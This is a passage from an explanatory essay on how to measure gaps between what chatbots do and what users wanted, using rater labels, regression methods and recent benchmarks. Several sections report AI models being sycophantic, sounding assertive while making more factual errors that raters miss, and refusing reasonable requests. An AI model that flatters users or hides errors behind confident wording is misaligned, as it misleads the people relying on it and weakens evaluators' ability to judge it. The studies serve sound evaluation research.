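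Difference scores are unreliable for some data but not for others. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that differences between test scores have a poor reputation because of misleading assumptions about the numbers in the formulas for their reliability. *A Reassessment of the Reliability of Difference Scores* reports reasonably good reliability for the gap between customers' expectations and their experience.

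SERVQUAL's developers also replied that their approach gave richer diagnostic information. Elliott, a marketing researcher who compared the two questionnaires, concluded that SERVQUAL may be more useful for strategic decisions. That is a good reason to collect both ratings, but they can provide this information without being subtracted from each other.

### Modelling both ratings together

A reliable difference can still mislead because subtracting one rating from the other discards the level of both, as Edwards (2001) points out in *Ten Difference Score Myths*. A difference of zero could mean that someone wanted little detail and got little, or wanted a lot and got a lot.

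Subtracting one rating from the other can also make wishes or expectations seem to matter when they don't. Many studies found that employees were more satisfied the more their experience of a job exceeded their expectations. Later studies that kept the two ratings separate found that satisfaction depended on people's experience, whatever they had expected. The difference had predicted satisfaction because it was calculated partly from the experience rating.

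Edwards's alternative is a regression that includes both ratings. Let Z be an outcome such as satisfaction, X the detail in the reply and Y the detail that the rater wanted. Using the difference to predict satisfaction means fitting

Z = b₀ + b₁(X − Y)

which forces X and Y to have equal and opposite effects. Giving Y its own coefficient lets the developer test whether that is true. If satisfaction might peak where the two ratings meet, the equation also needs squared terms:

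Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

Using the squared gap, (X − Y)², means assuming that b₁ and b₂ are zero, b₃ equals b₅, and b₄ is −2 times b₃.

Edwards, in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, applies this to 358 job seekers who rated how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted and how satisfied they were with the job. With variety measured from the middle of the scale, the result was

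Z = 5.628 + 0.314X − 0.118Y − 0.145X² + 0.299XY − 0.102Y²

Predicted satisfaction is 5.9 when both ratings are one point above the middle and 5.5 when both are one point below, although the gap is zero in both cases. Satisfaction peaked when the job offered somewhat more variety than the person wanted. Edwards puts this excess at about 0.5 points, but the equation implies about 0.8 when the two ratings are equally far from the middle. Using a squared gap would have forced the peak to occur at a gap of zero.

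Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, reports that dropping such constraints nearly tripled the variance explained in an earlier analysis of job satisfaction. Some improvement was inevitable, because adding free coefficients never worsens a regression's fit to its own data. *Further insight and additional inference methods for polynomial regression* lists the complexity of polynomial regression as one of the main objections to it, and Edwards (2009), in *Latent variable modeling in congruence research*, acknowledges that the method assumes ratings have no measurement error.

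It also needs an outcome to predict. A developer who only wants to report how much detail people got and how much they wanted can give both averages, the gap between them and the spread of individual gaps. Edwards's objections apply when someone uses the gap to explain something else, such as satisfaction, or publishes the gap without the two ratings.

Asking raters "How far was this from what you wanted?" probably can't replace asking separately what the model did and what they wanted it to do. Edwards reanalysed a study in which people rated how much of 13 job features they had, how much they wanted, and how far apart the two were. If people had simply subtracted one rating from the other, the two ratings should have predicted the reported gap almost perfectly. Instead, they explained between 7% and 70% of its variance, with a median of 28%. Rating errors and a coarse five-point scale for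 the gap would account for some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

Sorting the differences into "too little", "about right" and "too much" also doesn't help. According to Edwards, dividing them into three equal groups reduces the variance they explain by about 26%, which weakens a study about as much as losing 28% of its participants.

### Counting some mismatches as worse than others

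A needless question wastes a few seconds, while a missed one can leave the user with the wrong answer. The developer can account for this difference by multiplying the number of mismatches of each kind by a weight and dividing the total by the number of replies. One way to set the weights is to use raters' overall scores for each reply. Suppose the raters of the 100 replies gave, on average, 4.1 points out of five to welcome answers, 3.4 to needless questions, 4.3 to welcome questions and 2.6 to missed ones. A needless question then scores 0.7 points lower than a welcome answer, and a missed question scores 1.7 points lower than a welcome question, so the weights could be 0.7 and 1.7.

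The weighted mismatch is (25 × 1.7 + 5 × 0.7) / 100, or 0.46 points per reply. If a second chatbot misses 10 questions and asks 30 needless ones, its mismatch rate is higher, at 40% compared with 30%, but its weighted mismatch is lower, at 0.38. The second chatbot has the lower weighted mismatch whenever a missed question is more than five-thirds as bad as a needless one. Developers who want to allow for both severity and chance can use the weighted version of Cohen's kappa.

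Scores like these measure how displeased raters were, which may have little to do with harm. A rater who never learns that "Aileen Quinn" was the wrong answer may give it full marks. For medical or financial advice, a developer would do better to base the weights on the likely consequences, although people will disagree about those. Publishing the unweighted table lets readers who disagree apply their own weights.

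## Whether raters can report behaviour without judging it

The corrections for raters' mistakes don't work if raters' wishes affect what they think the chatbot did. When a chatbot names Aileen Quinn and then asks which film the user meant, a rater who wanted a name may record "answered", while a rater who is tired of chatbots' questions may record "asked a clarifying question".

This kind of bias can raise or lower the measured mismatch rate. If 30 of 100 replies are true mismatches, but raters record the behaviour they wanted for six of them, the measured rate falls to 24%. If they instead mark six badly written answers as refusals, although they wanted an answer and got one, it rises to 36%. Asking the same people again may not expose this bias, since they would probably repeat it.

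### Spotting a feature and judging a violation

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people report the same facts when a rule depends on them. They wrote four rules, covering clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each rule listed three forbidden features. For example, a dog broke the pet rule if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. They collected 2,000 photos or comments for each rule. Across the study, they recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks.

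In the descriptive condition, people marked whether each of the three features was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of them. In the normative condition, people read the rule, decided whether the photo or comment broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, and nobody took part in both conditions for the same rule.

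The descriptive condition produced more violations than the other condition under all four rules, so judging a violation involves more than spotting features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. If 14 out of 20 people ticked a forbidden feature for a dog, typically only 10 or 11 out of another 20 would say that the dog broke the rule. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of comments. Among meals whose features people had disagreed about, the difference was significant for 63%.

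Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap. Another group marked the features after learning the setting but not the rule. For dogs, they heard that the question was whether the animals "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". Their answers still differed from those in the normative condition, and for meals and dogs their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who knew nothing about the setting.

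Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. Part of the gap could also arise because people who report on three features have more chances to make a mistake than people who give a single verdict. If people wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, independently, then 14% of them will tick at least one for a dog that has none of them (1 − 0.95³). But this can't explain the whole gap, because people in the descriptive condition were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 features taken one at a time. That comparison is imperfect too, because people in the normative condition marked features as reasons for a verdict, so anyone who had just approved a dog had little reason to mark it as large.

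A developer can't take raters' labels of what a model did, apply an if-then rule and assume that the result is what people would have decided. For example, Su and Cardie assume that a chatbot should respond to an ambiguous question by asking one back. Raters may agree that a question was ambiguous and that the chatbot answered it immediately, yet see nothing wrong. A developer also can't infer what raters noticed from their judgements. A rater who says that a reply broke no rule against financial advice may still have noticed some financial advice in it.

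Language models' answers to the two kinds of question also differ. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compares models' descriptive and normative verdicts on the same scenarios, classing each verdict as equal or unequal. Qwen3-32B's verdict changed between the two questions in 36% of scenarios, from unequal to equal in 21% and from equal to unequal in 15%. GPT-5.5 gave a descriptive verdict of "equal" in all 150 hiring scenarios but a normative verdict of "unequal" in 66, so its descriptive verdicts could not help predict which 66 those would be.

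Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted people's verdicts on new photos and comments. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Some loss of accuracy was expected, since the test used the other kind of label, but the loss was comparable to that from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. The models were small by current standards, but a larger model trained on descriptive labels would also learn to predict descriptions instead of verdicts.

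The study does not directly test the two-label design, because its normative condition asked people to apply someone else's rule rather than say what they wanted. The gap may also run in a different direction for AI models, since people may be lenient towards a dog owner who could lose an apartment but have no such reason to spare a chatbot. The safest conclusion is that only a question like "Did the reply refuse?" can supply an observed label, because "Did the reply wrongly refuse?" also asks for a judgment.

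### Errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an older study, gives a better idea of which observed labels are vulnerable. One group of people checked 900 texts for ten types of error, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models and the rest the human-written originals.

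They then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller effects, so a developer who looked only at the scores could easily overlook them. Four types of error had no effect, but they appeared in under 1% of the texts. The effect of factual errors may be underestimated, because the checkers missed most of them, and measuring an error badly makes its effect look smaller.

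The researchers also planted replies to the wrong request, such as a summary under a different news article. The mismatch should not affect whether the summary's facts are true or whether it contradicts itself. Yet people reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the planted replies, though not more repetition or refusals. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people formed a bad first impression, which influenced their answers about errors. Instructions to judge each type of error separately, and to judge facts regardless of the request, were not enough to prevent this.

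This is mildly encouraging for the two-label design. Bad impressions affect how raters report errors that take work to check, but not obvious errors, and most behaviour categories are closer to obvious errors. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. However, the refusal question also required a judgement, because it counted only refusals of reasonable requests.

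In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Separate groups again marked errors and rated quality, and the researchers checked some of the replies for errors themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of replies with factual errors was:

| Instruction to the model | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
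| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 replies in each style, so their ranking of the styles is uncertain, but the raters clearly missed far more errors when a reply sounded confident. More assertive replies also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, so asking for an overall preference doesn't avoid the problem.

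A list of behaviour categories should therefore leave out anything a rater has to research, such as "answered correctly". The rater can record that the chatbot named an actress, and someone with a cast list can check whether the name is correct.

### What raters have heard about the model

Raters may also form an impression of a model before the conversation starts. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people were each shown a web page describing the model they were about to use. A third of the descriptions were accurate, a third oversold the model and a third undersold it. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then worked with their model to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

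Before starting, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those with an undersold model. The ratings moved closer together after use, but Morabito and colleagues report that a gap remained. They tested the initial gap and the later changes for significance, but did not test the final gap, so it is unclear how much of it would appear again if the experiment were repeated. The descriptions had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, but better models did produce better work.

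People thought better of a model when they felt it had met their expectations, and their opinions had little to do with how good their work was. The paper's title presents this as a sign that people rate the marketing. But the same people reported both their opinions and whether the model had met their expectations, so a good mood could have raised both answers. GPT-5's scores were also a noisy measure of quality, correlating at only about 0.3 with human scores. The randomly assigned descriptions are stronger evidence. In the last task, people rated undersold models 2.37 out of 3 for meeting expectations and oversold models 2.06.

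None of these people labelled what the model had done, so the experiment shows that descriptions affect opinions, but not whether they affect observed labels. An effect on labels would be hard to test in live conversations. In the last task, people with oversold models sent more and shorter messages, while those with undersold models worked more collaboratively. If the two groups had recorded different behaviour, the models might really have behaved differently. A better test would have both groups label the same finished conversations.

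### The conflation gap

In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audit NormAd-ETI, a benchmark about etiquette, and their audit offers a way to measure how much one judgement biases another. The benchmark has 2,615 short stories set in 75 countries, and a model has to say whether someone's behaviour is acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neither". "Neither" is the right answer when the rule paired with the story is irrelevant to it. Singh, Pathak and colleagues point out that each answer therefore combines two decisions, whether the rule applies and whether the person followed it.

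They asked seven models about each decision separately. If the rule is that guests take off their shoes, it applies both to a guest who does so and to one who walks in wearing boots. A model that calls the rule irrelevant only in the second story is letting its disapproval affect a factual answer. Singh and colleagues measure this with

conflation gap = share of rule-breaking stories marked "does not apply" − share of rule-following stories marked "does not apply"

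The rule applies to every story in both groups, so the gap should be zero. When the models were shown the rule, the gap averaged 38 percentage points across five small open models, ranging from 6 to 60. For two frontier models, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini-3.8-flash, it was less than one point. Asking one of the small models, Gemma-4B, to write a short rationale before answering reduced its gap from 56 points to 15.

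A small gap doesn't always mean that a model has made the two decisions separately. When the prompt named only a country and gave no rule, the small models' average gap fell to 2 points, largely because several of them answered "does not apply" to nearly everything. Anyone reporting a conflation gap should also report how often the labeller gives that answer overall.

Singh and colleagues also put both decisions into one question with four options. With the rule visible, the models recognised 94% of the irrelevant rules, up from 47% with the original question. But their accuracy on the other stories dropped from 92% to 55%, because they now called many relevant rules irrelevant. Combined options such as "answered, but should have asked" might lead raters to make similar errors, though the audit tested only models.

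The audit has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for people. But the calculation is easy to adapt. Suppose independent labellers agree that 200 replies are clarifying questions, 100 that the user wanted and 100 that the user didn't. If the users recorded "asked a clarifying question" for 96 of the wanted questions and 84 of the unwanted ones, the gap would be 12 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance.

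Unwelcome questions might also be harder to spot, perhaps because they come at the end of a long reply. To rule this out, researchers could show all raters the same replies and randomly tell half of them that the user was in a hurry and half that the user wanted to be understood correctly. Any difference in the observed labels beyond chance would come from what raters were told the user wanted. None of the studies described here included this experiment, although it would test the central assumption of the two-label design more directly than any of them. Its main weakness is that raters may be influenced less by a wish they imagine than by one they actually have.

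### One rater or two

If one person supplies the preferred label and another the observed label, the first person's wishes can't affect the second label. Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence on this choice. They had one group check text for errors and then give it an overall score, while a separate group also gave overall scores. The error-checkers' scores were more closely related to the errors than the separate group's were. The researchers conclude that checking for errors had primed people to care about them. This may be right, but the correlations could also be higher because the same misreadings and mood affected both of a person's answers. Average scores for the five sources of text differed by at most 0.13 points between the groups, so any priming had little effect on the averages.

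Designers of text-generation contests have separated judgements for a similar reason. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes collecting ratings of quality and naturalness separately to keep the correlation between them low. People rating naturalness didn't see the data the text was supposed to express. An outsider labelling a chatbot's behaviour needs to see the user's question, because a clarifying question is hard to recognise without it, but doesn't need to see the user's rating or preferred label.

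Two people may understand the categories differently, so a reasonable compromise is to ask users for both labels and have outsiders add a second observed label for a sample of replies. The developer can then calculate the conflation gap and, if the gap is small, use the users' own labels.

### Which question comes first

Research on juries suggests that the order in which people report facts and give a verdict could matter. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a classic study in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. In other experiments, people's reports of ambiguous facts shifted to fit the verdict they were leaning towards. But when Balagopalan and colleagues varied the order for some of their photos and comments, people found about as many violations whether they gave their verdict before or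 after marking the features. Simple rules may leave less room for such effects than a criminal trial does.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) found that the order of the questions affected how 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Some people labelled a batch of up to 50 tweets for one category, then labelled the same batch for the other. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive if that category came first and 54.4% if it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Order mattered less when people answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. People used each label least often when both questions were on a single screen, probably the most common layout. With that layout, they marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech.

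Neither study asked people what a chatbot did and what they wanted it to do, so the best order for those questions is untested. Kern and colleagues note that order affects survey answers about opinions more than answers about facts, which suggests that it would affect the preferred label more than the observed one. Nobody except the rater can check the preferred label. Both points favour asking for it first and having an outsider verify the observed label. A developer who can't afford outsiders could randomise the order and see whether the results differ.

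### Hiding the model's name

Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding which model people are using or measuring their expectations beforehand. Both seem sensible given their results, but everyone in the experiment read some description of the model, so we can't tell from it how much hiding the name would help. Regular users may also recognise a model by its style.

Hiding the name doesn't stop tone from influencing raters. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone affected raters even though they didn't know that anyone had told the models to use it. Rewriting every reply in the same neutral style before labelling might help, but it could also remove behaviour that raters are supposed to label, such as expressing doubt.

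### Observed labels from a model

A model that labels replies has no preference about who played Annie, but the conflation gaps above show that small models can still confuse what happened with whether it was acceptable. They did so even though Singh and colleagues asked about the two decisions in separate prompts.

Scoring each quality in a separate prompt seems to reduce the halo effect, in which one general impression influences several scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and found that separate prompts halved the effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was larger in models than in trained human graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the halo effect as the reason for having models judge one criterion at a time. For chatbot replies, the equivalent is to ask "Does this reply contain a refusal?"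 and "Does it contain a clarifying question?" separately, without asking whether the reply was good.

Models' labels also depend on details of the task that have nothing to do with approval. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models in 12 versions of the task, varying the order of the questions, whether they were asked together and how many tweets were in each prompt. Repeated runs of the same version agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. Agreement between versions was lower, at 0.76. Presenting six tweets at once instead of one reduced the share of tweets marked offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Across models and versions, the share marked as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

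The shares varied more between versions for models than for people, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points compared with about 3. People and models were given different versions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the variation means that a developer can't establish that a model's labels are sound by running the same prompt three times. The models' confidence scores didn't solve the problem either, because they predicted whether a model would repeat its label better than whether people would agree with it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that models often apply a different meaning of a criterion from the one defined in the prompt.

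A change in the labelling model can also look like a change in the chatbot. In Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer version of a model shifted essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts. A developer who tracks mismatches over several months could keep a similar set of replies with known labels and relabel them whenever the labelling model changes.

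## What studies of actual and wanted replies have found

None of the chatbot studies described so far asked the same person both what a reply did and what they had wanted it to do. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) asked both questions about 200 conversations on subjects such as money, family and religion. Other recent studies got the two answers from different people or from software, and some collected only one.

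### People who labelled their own conversations

Eleven adults in the United States talked to a chatbot without knowing which model it was. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Participants labelled every reply after the conversation, in the same session.

The labels were answers to 36 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the model ask a follow-up question?" and "Did the model try to guide or direct you?" GPT-4o mini suggested which questions were relevant to each reply, and participants could change the selection. They answered each selected question twice, once for the actual reply and once for what they would have preferred. Someone who answered "yes" and then "no" to the question about guidance had received direction they didn't want. Participants had to answer at least ten questions per reply, so the dataset should contain at least 10,000 pairs of labels.

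Yes-or-no questions let participants record that a reply contained both an answer and a question, and say separately whether they wanted each. But some of the 36 questions, such as "Was the emotional tone appropriate for the moment?", require participants to judge the reply instead of describing it. Hardly anyone wants an inappropriate tone, so the preferred answer is almost certain to be "yes", and the pair of answers amounts to a satisfaction rating. A mismatch rate that pooled all 36 questions would mix these ratings with real differences between what the chatbot did and what people wanted.

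Lubrano and colleagues don't report an overall mismatch rate. Others could calculate one from the published data, but it would mostly reflect a few people and older chatbots. Three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, and 119 of the conversations were with GPT-4o mini. Participants also knew how each conversation had turned out when they labelled its early replies, which may have changed what they said they had wanted.

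In the study, after a participant labelled a reply, the chatbot received the preferred labels and wrote a second version. The participant then wrote an ideal reply and compared all three. Comparing the first and second versions could show whether preferred labels help a chatbot write replies that people like better, which is the main reason a developer would collect them.

### Predicting what someone wanted

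Lubrano and colleagues used the labels mainly to test eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model read the conversations one turn at a time and predicted the participant's answers. The models got 83% to 86% of the observed labels right and 77% to 83% of the preferred ones. Every model did better on the observed labels, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, a summary by one of the two companies behind the study, concludes that a model can read a conversation accurately and still miss what the user wanted from it.

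That may be true, but the same gap would appear if participants' preferred labels were noisier than their observed ones. There is a little evidence that they are noisy. In a small trial, three people predicted participants' labels for seven of the conversations, and one of the three turned out to be the original participant in one of them. Weeks later, this person reproduced only 80.5% of their own preferred labels. By the earlier formula for repeated labels, 19.5% disagreement implies that each label is wrong about 11% of the time.

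If observed labels were wrong 5% of the time, for example, a model that correctly inferred 90% of the true labels of both kinds would appear to get 86% of the observed labels right and 81% of the preferred ones, close to the eleven models' results. One person's answers about one conversation can't establish an error rate. But until more participants have repeated some of their labels, the gap is weak evidence that models infer what happened more accurately than what people wanted.

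The accuracy figures also lack a baseline. If participants' preferred answer was "yes" 80% of the time, a model could score 80% by always predicting "yes".

People who hadn't taken part in the conversations also found it hard to predict what users wanted. The three people in the trial got 74% to 81% of the preferred labels right, while the models averaged 80% on the same conversations. The three agreed with each other on about 75% of these labels, with a kappa of 0.38 to 0.51. One of them had been a participant, but did only about seven points better on their own conversation than on the other six. If a developer had outsiders supply the preferred labels, roughly a fifth to a quarter would therefore probably differ from the user's own, although some of that difference is noise in the user's answers.

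Most models did not score better overall when the researchers gave them each participant's mood before the conversation and answers to psychological questionnaires. This test used only 25 conversations, but the result fits the PRISM results, in which people's general priorities were only weakly related to how they later judged particular replies.

The study also suggests that overall preferences and preferred labels can't stand in for each other, because the best model at predicting each did poorly on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the eleven models at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, getting 65% right where guessing would get 50%, but it was the worst at predicting preferred labels. Mistral Large was the best at predicting preferred labels but got only 52% of the overall preferences right.

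There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Across conversations, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was only −0.10, so they are close to unrelated rather than opposed. One of the three replies was also always the participant's own, so a model could have done well on overall preferences partly by recognising human writing.

The eleven models' average accuracy fell during a conversation, from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. If a model supplies the observed labels, checking only its labels for opening replies would therefore slightly overstate its accuracy.

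### Support, agreement and objective answers

Noshin, Dip and colleagues (2026), in *BenSyc*, also studied replies to personal problems, but they collected no preferred labels. They sorted replies to 1,078 posts from Reddit communities in Bangladesh and West Bengal into five categories: invalidation (pushing back against the poster), neutral (taking no clear side), support (offering comfort without endorsing the poster's view of events), validation (agreeing with that view), and escalation (encouraging more blame or conflict).

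GPT-5.5 proposed labels for comments by other Reddit users, and two native Bengali speakers corrected them. GPT-5.5 also labeled the chatbots' replies, and it agreed with two human reviewers on about 83% and 86% of a sample. Nobody asked the posters what kind of reply they had wanted.

Without that information, the results depend heavily on which categories the researchers count as bad. They count support, validation and escalation as sycophantic, which gives rates of 70% for GPT-5.4-mini, 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 92.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. If only validation and escalation count, the rates fall to 25%, 25% and 66%. So Qwen2.5-7B looks much worse than GPT-5.4-mini on the first definition and about the same on the second. A poster who wanted comfort and got it would have recorded a match, so labels for the replies posters wanted would help to show which definition is more useful.

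The same confusion affects a second test, in which models had to spot sycophantic comments. The labels used to score them counted emotional support as sycophantic, but the models' instructions included the line "Emotional support alone is NOT sycophancy." GPT-5.5 found only 32% of the comments labelled sycophantic, and it may have missed some of the others because it followed its instructions.

Noshin and colleagues labelled 54% of the selected human comments sycophantic, a lower share than for any of the chatbots. These popular comments show what other people chose to say and what readers approved of, but the posters may have wanted a different reply. The researchers also skipped top comments that took no clear side, which affects the 54%.

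Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, found that people expect objective information more often from an AI than from another person when asking the same question. The models they tested tended to assume something different. When the models were asked to guess what the writers of messages about personal problems were looking for, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of the answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn from conversations between people and so carry over what people expect of each other.

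This explanation is plausible, and there is some evidence that the assumptions affect behaviour. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, to identify each assumption. They then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the model was replying. Most of the changes made replies more or less sycophantic as predicted, but changing the assumption that the user wanted objectivity had the opposite effect to the one predicted. People expect more objectivity from an AI, but making a model assume that they want it may not remedy sycophancy.

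The models' stated guesses are also only a rough guide to what users want. In one check, human raters saw a model's first, fifth and tenth most likely guesses about a user and picked the best one. They chose the first guess more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

An expectation is also not quite the same as a wish. Someone may expect a chatbot to be objective and still enjoy being told they are right, as many participants did in the flattery experiments described earlier. Raters could therefore give different labels when asked "What did you expect?" than when asked "What did you want?"

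### The language of the reply

The language of a reply is easier to label than its tone. Bilingual people often mix languages when they type to a chatbot. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found that users specified the language of the reply in only 45 of 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English.

They then wrote two kinds of prompts. The simple ones use the grammar of one language and a few words from the other, such as an English question about exercise with "warm-up set" in Korean. The user presumably wants an answer in English. The complex ones combine an instruction in one language with a text in the other. Someone who asks in Korean whether an AI wrote an English passage probably wants the answer in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for edits to the passage wants the edited text in English.

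Six people, three native speakers of each language, said which language they would expect, and software identified the language of the models' replies. The six had not written the prompts, so they were a panel rather than users labelling their own conversations. They gave the wanted language without seeing a reply, much as Sparrow's raters said in advance whether it should search the internet.

Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not reply in the expected language for 14% to 39% of the simple prompts and 32% to 42% of the complex ones. Oh and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least two raters agreed, and they reworded requests to write something as ordinary questions because raters had disagreed about them. The rates therefore describe cases where the language people wanted was fairly clear, and they don't show how often chatbots disappoint bilingual users in general.

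When the prompt stated which language to use, all the models were almost always right. They could write in the wanted language but had failed to work out which one it was. Telling them to reason step by step first did not solve the problem and often made the results worse.

In most mismatches, the model replied in the language that wasn't English. When the test was extended to other languages, GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions that contained some Chinese words. Models were also more likely to reply in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its role in the sentence.

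Raters also judged how much a reply in the wrong language would matter. They could call it trivial, uncomfortable enough that they would specify the language next time, or so bad that they would reject the reply and ask again. They chose one of the two more serious ratings for over 92% of the simple prompts. Because this scale ties severity to what a user would do next, its ratings are probably easier to compare between people than scores out of five. However, the raters were imagining a bad reply, and people may put up with more than they think.

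Oh and colleagues substantially reduced the problem with about 1,000 training examples and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The improvement carried over to harder prompts and to languages not in the examples. As with Sparrow's searches, ordinary comparisons could fix the mismatch once the designers knew which behaviour to vary.

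### Advice when people agree and when they don't

Most people who ask a question about exercise want a reply in the language they asked in, but when a question asks for advice, people may disagree about what someone should do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) separated situations where people agree from situations where they don't. Its framework, STAR, starts with statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. A language model turned each statement into realistic requests for advice with two possible courses of action. For instance, a manager who is frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit the fear to the team or hide it.

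Three people checked each scenario, and 2,262 passed. For each of these, ten other people said which action was preferable. According to Google Research's summary of the study, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, they came from a pool of 550, so each judged about 41 scenarios on average. Twenty-five models then gave advice in their own words, 20 times per scenario, and Gemini 3 Flash recorded which action each reply recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of these labels and agreed with all of them, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

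The raters' choices aren't quite preferred labels, because the raters said which action was better, not what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers had also told the models to commit to one action, so either recommendation would have disappointed a user who wanted to hear the case for both.

Taubenfeld and colleagues counted a consensus when at least eight of the ten raters chose the same action. Even some of the strongest models favored the other action in 15% to 20% of these scenarios. They matched the consensus least often when exactly eight raters agreed and more often when all ten did. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did much worse. Where the consensus was weaker, they often matched it little more than half the time, about as often as guessing would.

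Some of the misses are probably due to the small panels. If the public were evenly split on a scenario, eight or more of ten raters would still choose the same action about 11% of the time by chance. So some scenarios with an apparent consensus may actually divide people. But the small panels can't explain the clearest cases. For example, all ten raters thought that someone with five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland should check their work schedule and savings first, while Grok 4 told the person to book it at once.

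Other disagreements are harder to call mistakes. Nine out of ten raters thought the frightened manager should hide the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it because openness builds trust. The study has no evidence about which advice works better.

When a scenario evenly divided raters, more than 91% of a model's 20 replies to it still recommended the same action, on average. Models from different companies also tended to agree. In samples of one reply from each of ten models, at least 83% of the replies recommended the same action on average, however divided the raters were. By comparison, the more common side in ten coin tosses comes up about 62% of the time on average. A user who dislikes one chatbot's advice is therefore likely to get much the same advice from another.

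Taubenfeld and colleagues measure this with the difference between the share of people who chose an action and the share of a model's replies that recommended it. If half of the people choose an action and the model always recommends it, the gap is 50 percentage points. They are careful to say that a chatbot needn't aim for a gap of zero, and a little arithmetic supports them. Let h be the share of people who want a particular action and m the share of replies that recommend it. If the model knows nothing about which person it is talking to, then

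mismatch rate = h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

When people are evenly divided, h is 0.5 and the mismatch rate is 50% whatever the model does. If 70% of people want the action, a model that always recommends it gives unwanted advice to 30% of people, while a model that copies the human split and recommends it 70% of the time gives unwanted advice to 42%. Varying the advice at random would protect the range of choices across society, but more users would get advice they didn't want. To do better on both counts, the model has to find out something about the user, for example by asking a question first.

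By this formula, in scenarios where eight out of ten people agree, a model that always matched the majority's choice would still differ from 20% of individual choices. If it matched the majority in 83% of those scenarios, it would differ from about 30%.

### Acceptable behaviour and first choices

People may be content with several kinds of behaviour even when their first choices differ. *InterSocialBench* (2026) used a Chinese-language questionnaire to ask 100 people how a companion robot should behave in everyday scenarios. Participants marked which candidate behaviours were appropriate and which one they preferred.

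In one scenario, 12 people considered quiet companionship from the robot appropriate, but only one of the 16 valid first choices was for it. Eleven were for docking, which presumably means returning to the charger. Suppose only those 16 people judged the scenario and the robot kept them company quietly. The mismatch rate would be 94% if anything other than a person's first choice counted as a mismatch, but 25% if only behaviour the person hadn't marked as appropriate counted. Both figures come from the same answers, so anyone who publishes a mismatch rate needs to say which question it is based on.

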